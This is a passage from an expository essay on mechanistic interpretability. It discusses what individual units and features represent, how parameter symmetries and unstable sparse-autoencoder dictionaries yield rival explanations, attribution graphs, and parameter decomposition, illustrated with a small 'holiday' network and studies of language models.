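Two other philosophical papers dispute parts of the scheme. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. For example, if H1 also fed an output for price, it could represent a property for one output and not for the other. The paper also argues that misrepresentation need not be a criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds that criterion redundant for its own purposes too,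 but adds others, such as coherence. For hidden units, misrepresentation seems worth keeping, because correcting a mistake tests a label on inputs where what the network represents differs from what is true.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

A label for one unit is usually part of a larger claim about how the network reaches its answer. Causal abstraction tests the whole claim. Researchers write down an algorithm, which consists of variables and a rule for calculating each one, and a map from the network's activations to those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable always has the same effect as the matching intervention on the activations.

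The labels for H1 and H2 form a small algorithm of this kind. It works out whether a holiday has neither nature nor flying and whether the place is hot, and answers "dislikes" if either is true. To test the part about H1, we can take each of the 32 holidays, swap in H1's activation from each of the 32 in turn, and compare the network's answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap. They agree in 898 of the 1,024 cases, or 88%. This score means little without a baseline, since they would agree in 816 cases, or 80%, even if H1 were stuck at 0 for every holiday. One reason the baseline is so high is that H2 alone decides the answer for most hot places.

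In larger networks, the variables may not match single units, so researchers transform a layer's activations, swap part of the result, and reverse the transformation. They usually train the transformation to make the swaps succeed, and restrict it to a rotation or something similar, so that each variable corresponds to a set of directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens without it.

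They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every output. The network must also have enough units, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's variables. These conditions are at least roughly plausible for language models.

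The reason resembles the problem with powerful probes. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activations and look up what the algorithm's variable should be. After a swap, it can select activations that make the rest of the network produce the required answer. The map is then performing the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

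Experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Using flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't do the task at all, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do it.

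Three restrictions help to restore content to the claim:

- **Linear maps.** These came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own progress during training.
- **A limit on complexity.** As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough. A match that needs only a simple map is therefore better evidence than one that needs a complicated map.
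- **New cases.** When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the map's training data, the flexible map failed.

None of these solves the problem completely. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but can't justify the preference formally, and a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* says that the hypothesis may hold or fail depending on the model, the layer, the feature and the data, so researchers have to justify the restriction to linear maps case by case. McCoy and colleagues' edits of letters and words are less open to this objection than many results, because their formula was simple and they tested it on combinations kept out of its training.

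### When can we say "this unit represents X"?

Researchers often claim more than their experiments support. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This doesn't mean half the findings are wrong. The figure also depends on how Joshi and colleagues interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

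If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. If adding a direction to the activations makes the model refuse, then the direction can be used to control refusal in the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the direction is *the* refusal mechanism, and it might also affect other behavior.

Counterfactual claims are the most demanding on Joshi and colleagues' ladder. Some are easy to check in a small network, since anyone can rerun the network on the same holiday with H1 set to 0. It is harder to say what a chatbot would have done if it had represented a particular request as harmless, because many different changes to its activations might count as representing the request that way.

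Hu and colleagues add that showing that a component matters does not by itself show what it does. They recommend stating in advance what the component is supposed to do and predicting from that which later quantities should change, when, and which should stay the same. They also advise treating the choice of a unit, direction or circuit as a hypothesis, since the information might be organised at another level.

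The unit that picked out JavaScript in Dravid and colleagues' study is a good candidate for further testing. They found that it was active for little else in the code they used. To show that it represents the language, researchers would have to rule out narrower labels, for instance by testing it on JavaScript that lacks the language's most distinctive keywords. Then they could take a program in another language and swap in the unit's activation from a JavaScript file. If the unit represents the language, the model should become more likely to continue the program in JavaScript, keeping its purpose and variable names, and the effect should be larger than for randomly chosen units.

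Researchers could also look for files that the model mistakes for JavaScript. If the unit is active for those files, and lowering its activation corrects the mistake, then the unit's error explains the model's error. If swapping the unit's activation didn't have the expected effect, the result would be harder to interpret, because other units might carry the same information. A claim about a group of units would then be more appropriate.

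A unit that passed all these tests would represent JavaScript by Harding's criteria, at least for the task of continuing code. Someone who shares Ramsey's doubts could still call it a relay. A different account of the same network might also pass the tests equally well.

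## Whether there is one correct way to divide a network into meaningful parts

Rival accounts of a network are easy to produce because some changes to its weights leave all its outputs the same. The simplest such change is to swap two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's outputs, so a unit's position in its layer cannot have anything to do with what it means.

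One can also turn a sigmoid unit upside down. Because f(−z) = 1 − f(z), changing the sign of H1's bias and incoming weights in the holiday network replaces its activation with 1 − H1. To compensate, H1's output weight changes from −8.5 to +8.5, and the output bias changes from 4.36 to 4.36 − 8.5, or −4.14:

Reversed H1 = f(−1.63 + 2.0·Culture + 4.43·Fly − 2.5·Hot − 2.4·Music + 6.1·Nature)

Likes = f(−4.14 + 8.5·Reversed H1 − 8.8·H2)

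For a holiday with none of the five features, the unit's activation is now 0.16 instead of 0.84, but Likes is still 0.06, and the other 31 predictions also stay the same. Yet the natural label for the unit has changed from "neither nature nor flying" to "nature or flying".

H2 can be reversed in the same way. With both units reversed, the output bias is −12.94, and Likes is high only when both activations are high. The original network seemed to follow the rule "dislikes a holiday that is hot or has neither nature nor a flight", while the new one seems to follow the logically equivalent rule "likes a holiday that is not hot and has nature or a flight".

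The activation function determines which changes are possible. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known changes, and the table adds the sigmoid.

| Activation function | Change that later weights can cancel out | Effect on a unit's label |
|---|---|---|
| Any, if all units in the layer use the same one | Swap two units | None, but it moves to another place |
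| Sigmoid | Replace activation a with 1 − a | Reverses it |
| Tanh (like the sigmoid, but from −1 to 1) | Replace a with −a | Reverses it |
| ReLU | Multiply a by any positive number | None |
| None | Replace the units with almost any mixture of them | Can destroy it |

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that sigmoid and tanh units do not allow the continuous rescaling that works for ReLU. A ReLU unit is hard to reverse because changing the sign of its incoming weights makes it active exactly when it used to be off, and other units then have to compensate.

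Swapping, reversing or rescaling hidden units changes only the notation. Anything true of H1 can be translated into something true of the reversed H1, just as a fuel gauge could show how much petrol has been used instead of how much is left. The translation covers the unit's effects too, since the original pushes the prediction towards "dislikes" and the reversed unit pushes it towards "likes". Reversal is, however, a reason not to label a unit by whatever makes it most active, as if a high activation always meant that something is present. Which end of a sigmoid unit's range counts as "present" is arbitrary. The choice is less arbitrary for a ReLU unit, because an activation of 0 passes nothing on.

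The last row of the table, on attention in transformers, is a more serious problem. Attention compares two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. Zhao and colleagues show that one can mix the numbers in the queries in almost any way and cancel the effect by mixing the numbers in the keys. So there is no reason to expect a single number in a query to have its own meaning, and the same is true of a single number in the residual stream.

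### What stays the same from one training run to the next

Two separately trained networks are rarely exact rearrangements of each other, which makes them harder to compare. An early comparison used NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to pronounce written English. It had 309 units, 80 of them hidden, and 18,629 weights. *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) describes how researchers took 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with a hard "k" sound, and averaged each hidden unit's activation over all the words containing that pairing. Typically, about 15 of the 80 hidden units were highly active. The researchers then grouped the 79 average patterns by similarity.

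The patterns for vowels and consonants formed two separate groups. Vowel patterns grouped by letter, so all the pronunciations of "a" were close together. Consonant patterns grouped mainly by sound, with "p" near "b". When the researchers trained NETtalk again from different random weights, it performed about equally well, but its individual hidden units responded very differently. The vowels grouped the same way in every network they analysed, while the consonant grouping varied more.

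NETtalk's design may partly explain this agreement. It gave each letter its own input unit and described each sound by features such as whether it is voiced, so similar sounds already had similar target outputs. Averaging also hides how much the pattern for one pairing varies between words. But neither point explains why the groups were much more stable than the units.

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the meaning of an activation pattern is its position among the other patterns, a view known as state-space semantics. This has an advantage over labelling single units, since swapping or reversing sigmoid units doesn't change the distance between any two patterns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised two objections in 1992. The first was that brains differ in how many neurons they have and how these connect, so it is unclear how to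 compare positions in different brains. The second was that even a good measure of similarity would not do what a theory of meaning must, such as determine what a word refers to or when a sentence is true.

Laakso and Cottrell answered the first objection with a measure that doesn't require the units to match. They listed the distances between every pair of patterns in each network and calculated how strongly the two lists correlate. For the layers of two and three units that represented red, orange and blue in an earlier example, the correlation is above 0.99. In 1998, Churchland used their work to reply to Fodor and Lepore.

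The objection about reference is harder to answer. As with other kinds of resemblance, the distances between patterns don't by themselves determine what the patterns stand for. Many defenders of the view reply by rejecting the traditional demands on a theory of meaning. They could also say that the network's inputs and outputs determine what the patterns are about, but then a pattern's meaning would no longer be its position alone.

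Two networks can also give identical answers but arrange their patterns differently. Suppose two ReLU units respond to three inputs with the patterns (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that (0, 0) is equally far from the other two. If we multiply the first unit's bias and incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's answers stay the same, but (1, 0) becomes (10, 0), which is ten times as far from (0, 0) as (0, 1) is.

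In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study networks with more hidden units than they need. One can duplicate units in such a network, add units that cancel each other out, or rescale units, all without changing the network's function. In networks that compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found pairs with exactly the same function whose patterns of similarity were almost uncorrelated. They also found pairs with different functions whose patterns of similarity were highly correlated.

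Testing units separately can also be misleading when their effects cancel out. If two identical units have output weights of +3 and −3, together they contribute nothing, but removing only one changes the output.

However, Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, only one arrangement is possible if the network has the smallest weights that can compute its function. In that arrangement, each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Many training methods favour small weights, which may partly explain why separately trained networks often agree. How networks learn can therefore support Churchland's view, but what they compute is not enough by itself.

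Some individual units, and not only groups of units, keep their meaning across training runs, though most seem to be specific to one run. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random weights and found that between 1% and 5% of units had a close counterpart in the other versions. Most of these units had a clear interpretation, like the JavaScript unit that Dravid and colleagues found later.

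### Dictionaries that change while the network stays the same

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations using a learned dictionary of directions, would give a better list of parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of items that do not break down further. They tested the last two properties, mainly on eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

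"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a dictionary was complete by adding entries to it from a larger one. If an added entry made the reconstruction of the activations more accurate, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. If it made the reconstruction worse, the entry duplicated information that was already there. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a 768-entry dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure".

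Larger dictionaries are more complete, but many of their entries seem to be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one large dictionary to express each one as a sum of about four simpler directions. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

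This is weaker evidence about the network than about the dictionary. The basic directions accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original ones. The direction for Einstein might also lie near those for scientists and Germany because the network treats these topics similarly, even if it doesn't build the first from the other two. Leask and colleagues concluded that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task, and were unsure whether canonical units exist.

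Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the division is unique by training sparse autoencoders on the same network, with the same data in the same order, and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the entries of two autoencoders' dictionaries to make the overall match as close as possible, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both within about 46 degrees of its partner's. This is a fairly close match in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are usually almost perpendicular.

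For a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 entries. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries, they shared only 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared entries were easy to label. For example, one dictionary had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with no close match in the other. Both dictionaries did have an entry for adverbs such as "often".

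An earlier study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), had found that training was robust to a change of random seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that such results came from smaller dictionaries and an older kind of sparse autoencoder, which penalises large entries. They mostly used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest entries and set the rest to 0. The older kind was also more stable in their own tests.

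In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared their dictionaries. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable entries tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them damaged the model's predictions far less than removing stable entries, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. The older kind of autoencoder had almost no unstable entries, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

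The unstable entries differed individually from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 reliably but divided the plane differently each time. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable entry in a real model.

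A dictionary can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They labelled and scored the entries automatically, much as OpenAI had done for the units of GPT-2 XL. The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially with the larger models.

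The random networks' entries mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. This is not very surprising, because a random network still gives different words different activations, and an entry that responds only to "the" is easy to label. In the trained networks, entries in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, but the scores did not reflect this difference. Recurrence is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, even though many of the labels still scored well.

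### Counting rival explanations

With a very small network, researchers can list every explanation of a certain kind instead of relying on a method that finds only one. The holiday network shows how rivals arise. These are its activations for the four holidays without culture, heat or music:

| Holiday | H1 | H2 | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing true | 0.84 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Fly only | 0.06 | 0.119 | 0.94 |
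| Nature only | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Fly and Nature | 0.0001 | 0.024 | 0.98 |

On the usual account, H1 counts as "on" above 0.5 and means "neither nature nor flying", and the person dislikes the holiday when H1 is on. We could instead count H1 as on above 0.03, so that it means "no nature", and H2 as on above 0.05, so that it means "a flight without nature". On this account, the person dislikes the holiday when H1 is on and H2 is off, which also fits all four rows.

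We can decide between the accounts by intervening on H2. If the rival account is right, turning H2 on for the holiday with nothing true should change the prediction to "likes". But when we raise H2 to 0.119, its value for a holiday with only a flight, Likes falls from 0.06 to 0.02. The rival account fits the activations but is wrong about the direction of H2's effect.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, exhaustively searched a network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the units and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. On average, each circuit's units could be assigned logical operations such as "and" and "or" in about 536 ways that were consistent with the activations. They did not separately count assignments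 that differ only in swapping 0 and 1, so reversing H1 would not have added to the total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. They searched by swapping activations, as in causal abstraction, which should have ruled out accounts like the rival one above. They still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

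As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. No network had only one circuit explanation. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either. But networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, which suggests that spare capacity is one reason there are so many.

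XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so it provides few chances to catch a wrong explanation. A richer task would provide more, but when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that one task can have several accurate circuits with little overlap, and attributes this to superposition.

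Some of the rival circuits may pass only because the test is weak. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two hidden units, A and B, each copy the same input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A gives the correct output for every input, and so does one with only B. They are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. But if the input is 0 and someone sets B to 1, the real output becomes 1, while the circuit without B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the result of every such change, so it is the correct one, but the original test could not identify it because it compared outputs without changing any units.

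Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for similar redundancy in three language models with one to two billion parameters. Yavuz gave the models questions that needed two steps, such as finding the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units and replaced their activations with those from a question that asked only for the country. This usually made the model prefer "France" to "Paris", while replacing the activations of 12 random units never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 selected units.

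A few units were often enough to change the model's preferred answer. The full group changed it on 28 questions, and on 17 of these, two subsets with no units in common could each change it alone. This was true for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model had been less sure of its answer, but only 4 of the 13 on which it had been more sure. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less sure and more sure after seeing some of the results, so the exact difference is tentative.

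The finding is less strange than it sounds because the units' effects mostly added up. When the original answer has only a small lead, several different sets of units can each be enough to overturn it. Similarly, many different groups of voters could have changed the result of a close election, even though each person cast a definite vote.

### When two accounts really conflict

One could conclude from this that there is no fact about what a network's parts are, only more and less useful ways of describing them. Méloux and colleagues take this possibility seriously and compare it to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. However, the comparison may count against this conclusion, because physicists can translate between the two formulations and rarely worry about which is true.

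Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found circuits that seem compatible in this way. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that involves repeating a sequence of tokens, and varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

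Some differences matter more. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. And the two accounts of H1 and H2 can't both be right, since they imply different effects from raising H2.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different parts of a network, so their totals probably overstate how many explanations really conflict. If parts A and B are both copies of the input, then "A carries the input" and "B carries the input" are both true, and only the claim that A alone carries it is false. Explanations that attribute different algorithms to the same network are harder to reconcile.

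Much of the variation between dictionaries comes from poor tools. Paulo and Belrose used the same network throughout, so the differences between their dictionaries can't be differences in what it represents. Better methods should help, but no method can determine whether H1 or its reversed version is the true one. The same may be true of the plane that held 20 features, if later layers use only the position in the plane and treat no direction within it as special. If a later unit does respond to one direction, that is a reason to prefer a description that includes that direction.

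If two accounts of a network's parts predict different results for some possible change to the network, at least one is wrong, and the problem is to find an experiment that distinguishes them. Accounts that make all the same predictions differ only in notation if each statement in one translates into the other. The hard cases are accounts that make the same predictions but attribute different steps to the network. It isn't clear that anything about the network could make one of them true and the other false.

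By this standard, many claims about single units are safer than the number of rivals suggests, as long as they concern one trained network. "Raising H1 makes this network predict dislikes" is true whatever happens in the next training run. A claim about how networks in general pronounce English or recognise a programming language must rest on something that recurs across runs. In NETtalk, the grouping of the sounds recurred, and for the unstable dictionary entries, the region they shared recurred.

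## Describing units by what they do: output effects, circuits and weights

The claim that raising H1 makes the network predict "dislikes" describes a unit by its effect, whereas a label such as "days of the week" describes what activates a unit. Interpretability researchers use both kinds of description, but the first suits their larger aim better. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. An algorithm consists of operations, so it may seem possible to explain a network fully by saying what its parts do, without settling what any of them stands for.

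### Two labels for one feature

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly in text about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model favoured words related to war. It takes both observations to suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

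The researchers studied about 12,000 features in four language models, most of them dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders and the rest single units. For an input-side label, they gave a language model the texts that most activated a feature. For an output-side label, they gave it a list of the tokens that the feature promotes. One way to get this list is to amplify the feature and record which tokens' scores change most. It takes less compute to apply the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for each token, directly to the feature's direction.

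Each label then went through two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five produced higher activations on average. In the output test, a language model received three sets of generated text, one from amplifying the feature and two from amplifying random features, and had to pick the set that fitted the label. Input-side labels usually did better on the input test and output-side labels on the output test, with gaps as large as 15% to 30%. Labels based on both kinds of evidence generally did best.

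A dictionary entry's effect on the output can also help researchers find inputs that activate it. They call an entry dead if no text in their collection activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead entries and built prompts from the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 576 of the entries, which had seemed dead only because the collection contained no text that activated them. The successful prompts were usually a single token after the start-of-text marker.

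The researchers compared the two labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41 cases, the two labels meant much the same thing. In 23, the output-side label was broader, and in another 23, the labels covered different aspects that made sense together, as with trade wars. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

When a feature's two labels differ but fit together, we don't need to decide which one gives its real meaning. One label describes the condition and the other the action in a rule such as "In text about business rivalry, make 'war' more likely". H1's labels, "neither nature nor flying" and "dislikes", form a rule in the same way. Unrelated labels are harder to interpret. One of them may be wrong, since both tests are easy to pass, or the feature may affect the output mostly through later layers, which the method that uses less compute skips.

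Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that few features have both a clear input role and a clear output role. They gave each feature an input score, the share of its most activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction promotes. Its output score measured how much more likely one of those 20 tokens became when they amplified the feature after the words "In my experience,". In two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between scored low on both.

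One early feature was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly after "She saw a" made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A late feature for "hair" had an input score of 0, but amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The late feature works like an instruction to mention hair. The early one also affects the output, but more as information about the input would.

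The distinction has a practical use in steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its text towards a topic. The paper introducing AxBench, a steering benchmark, had reported scores of 0.191 and 0.140 for sparse autoencoder features at two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Arad and colleagues reached 0.546 and 0.470 by keeping only features with high output scores. Their own run without this selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the selection accounts for only part of the gain. Asking for the topic in a prompt scored about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activity correlates most strongly with the desired behaviour isn't the best method either.

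### From "Dallas" to "say Austin"

Features in the middle layers need a different kind of description, because they mostly affect other features. One tool for tracing these effects is the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used in 2024 to look for circuits. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feedforward layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. Its features can therefore replace the layer's own units.

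Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method so that a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. When they replaced all the feedforward layers of an 18-layer model with such features, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of their test texts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the missing amounts back in and hold the attention fixed at its original values, which makes the output match exactly. The effect of one feature on another is then a single product:

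contribution = activation of the first feature × weight from the first to the second

The contributions to a feature add up to its total before the activation function, as they do for the output unit in the holiday network. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt to the answer. Researchers discard the weak contributions and group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million such features to trace how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features.

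These steps came from the substitute model, so the researchers tested them in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed Texas and activated the California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

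The circuit starts with features that detect something and ends with features that promote an answer. The Texas group holds the answer to a smaller question, which state Dallas is in, and the next step uses that answer. It fits neither description well, since the prompt doesn't contain "Texas" and the answer isn't "Texas". Ramsey accepts such intermediate answers as representations. The swap supports this reading, because California features from one prompt could do the same job in another. It would be hard to explain why the new answer was Sacramento without saying that one group stands for Texas and the other for California.

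The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it doesn't explain how the model's attention patterns are computed. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that training can lead a transcoder to represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps that gives the same answers. That bias would tend to hide a Texas step, so it can't easily explain why the researchers found one. It casts more doubt on the shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues say Claude uses alongside the two-step route.

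### Dividing the weights into operations

Attribution graphs still take features as their parts. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead, which brings it closer to describing a network purely by its operations. The earlier example of three features in two units shows the idea:

unit 1 = A − 0.5·B − 0.5·C

unit 2 = 0.87·B − 0.87·C

We could divide these weights by unit, with one part for each line. Processing an input that contains only feature B then requires both parts. Or we could divide them by feature, into "read A, write (1, 0)", "read B, write (−0.5, 0.87)" and "read C, write (−0.5, −0.87)". Processing the same input then requires only the part that reads B, and removing either or both of the others doesn't change the output. Parameter decomposition looks for divisions of the second kind.

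Dan Braun and colleagues introduced one such method in 2025, and Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues published a more scalable one later that year. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, develop it further and set four conditions:

1. The parts add up to the network's original weights.
2. Each input needs as few parts as possible.
3. Removing any combination of the parts that an input doesn't need, fully or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
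4. Each part is simple.

To meet the first and last conditions, they write each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = U1·V1ᵀ + U2·V2ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part measures how much of the direction V is in its input and writes that amount of the direction U. Δ is whatever the parts leave out. Another network estimates how much each part matters for each token, as an importance g from 0 to 1. The program can then scale the part by any number between g and 1, so it may remove a part with g = 0 but not one with g = 1. Training reduces this loss, where the β's set how much each term counts:

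loss = β1·(error under the worst removals) + β2·(error under random removals) + β3·(total importance) + β4·(frequency penalty) + β5·(size of Δ)

The error is the change in the network's output. The program searches for the combination of removals that causes the largest error. The frequency penalty discourages parts that matter for many different inputs, because one part can sometimes contain two unrelated operations.

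The third condition excludes sets of parts that meet the second condition perfectly but reveal nothing about the network. For example, someone could invent a separate part for each text in the training data, which reproduces the right output for that text and counts as unnecessary for all others. This fails the third condition because leaving in some of the supposedly unnecessary parts would ruin the output.

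In toy networks with known mechanisms, methods of this kind recovered the right parts even when the features were in superposition or a mechanism didn't correspond to any single unit, attention head or layer. The largest network that Bushnaq and colleagues divided into parts is a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They found about 10,000 active parts, and processing a token requires 205 of them on average. When they allowed the method up to eight times as many parts, the number it used hardly changed. The transcoders they compared it with kept splitting their features more finely as they grew, much as larger sparse autoencoders do.

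The division is only approximately right. With just the parts judged necessary for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Removing combinations of the supposedly unnecessary parts changed the output moderately when a search looked for damaging combinations for 20 steps, and drastically when it ran for 160.

Although the method divides up operations, people still describe the parts by their contents. One part in an attention layer responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". A third helps to predict emoticons. The researchers changed what this part writes to make the model produce ":o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

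In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that a network's weights alone don't determine the right way to divide them into parts, so they tie each part to a feature in the network's activations. One part in GPT-2 reads features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox and feeds another, which writes to features for news in general. To test whether the parts are easy to label, they showed a language model four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, it succeeded 57% of the time with this method and 22% with Bushnaq and colleagues' method, compared with 20% for guessing.

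This suggests that features help find parts that people can label in larger models. It doesn't show that the parts represent the network more accurately, because Cao and colleagues dropped the condition about removing any combination of parts. They also divided only one matrix of the Qwen model, though they divided all 72 in GPT-2 small.

### Addition on a clock face

Addition is a good test of these ideas because we know exactly what the network should compute. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" and found separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 left the approximate size mostly intact but changed the answer from 95 to 98.

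A single unit can't detect a particular sum directly. Suppose each number contributes a fixed amount to a unit's total. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the unit is active for both sums that make 5, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't. Some units therefore have to compute intermediate results, and their labels can look odd.

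Small networks trained on modular addition show what this work can be. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock: five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on such sums had learned to turn each number into sines and cosines, which are positions on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the number h would have the position (cos 30h°, sin 30h°). So 9 is at 270°, or (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, or (−0.87, 0.5). To add the numbers, the network can add their angles with the usual formulas:

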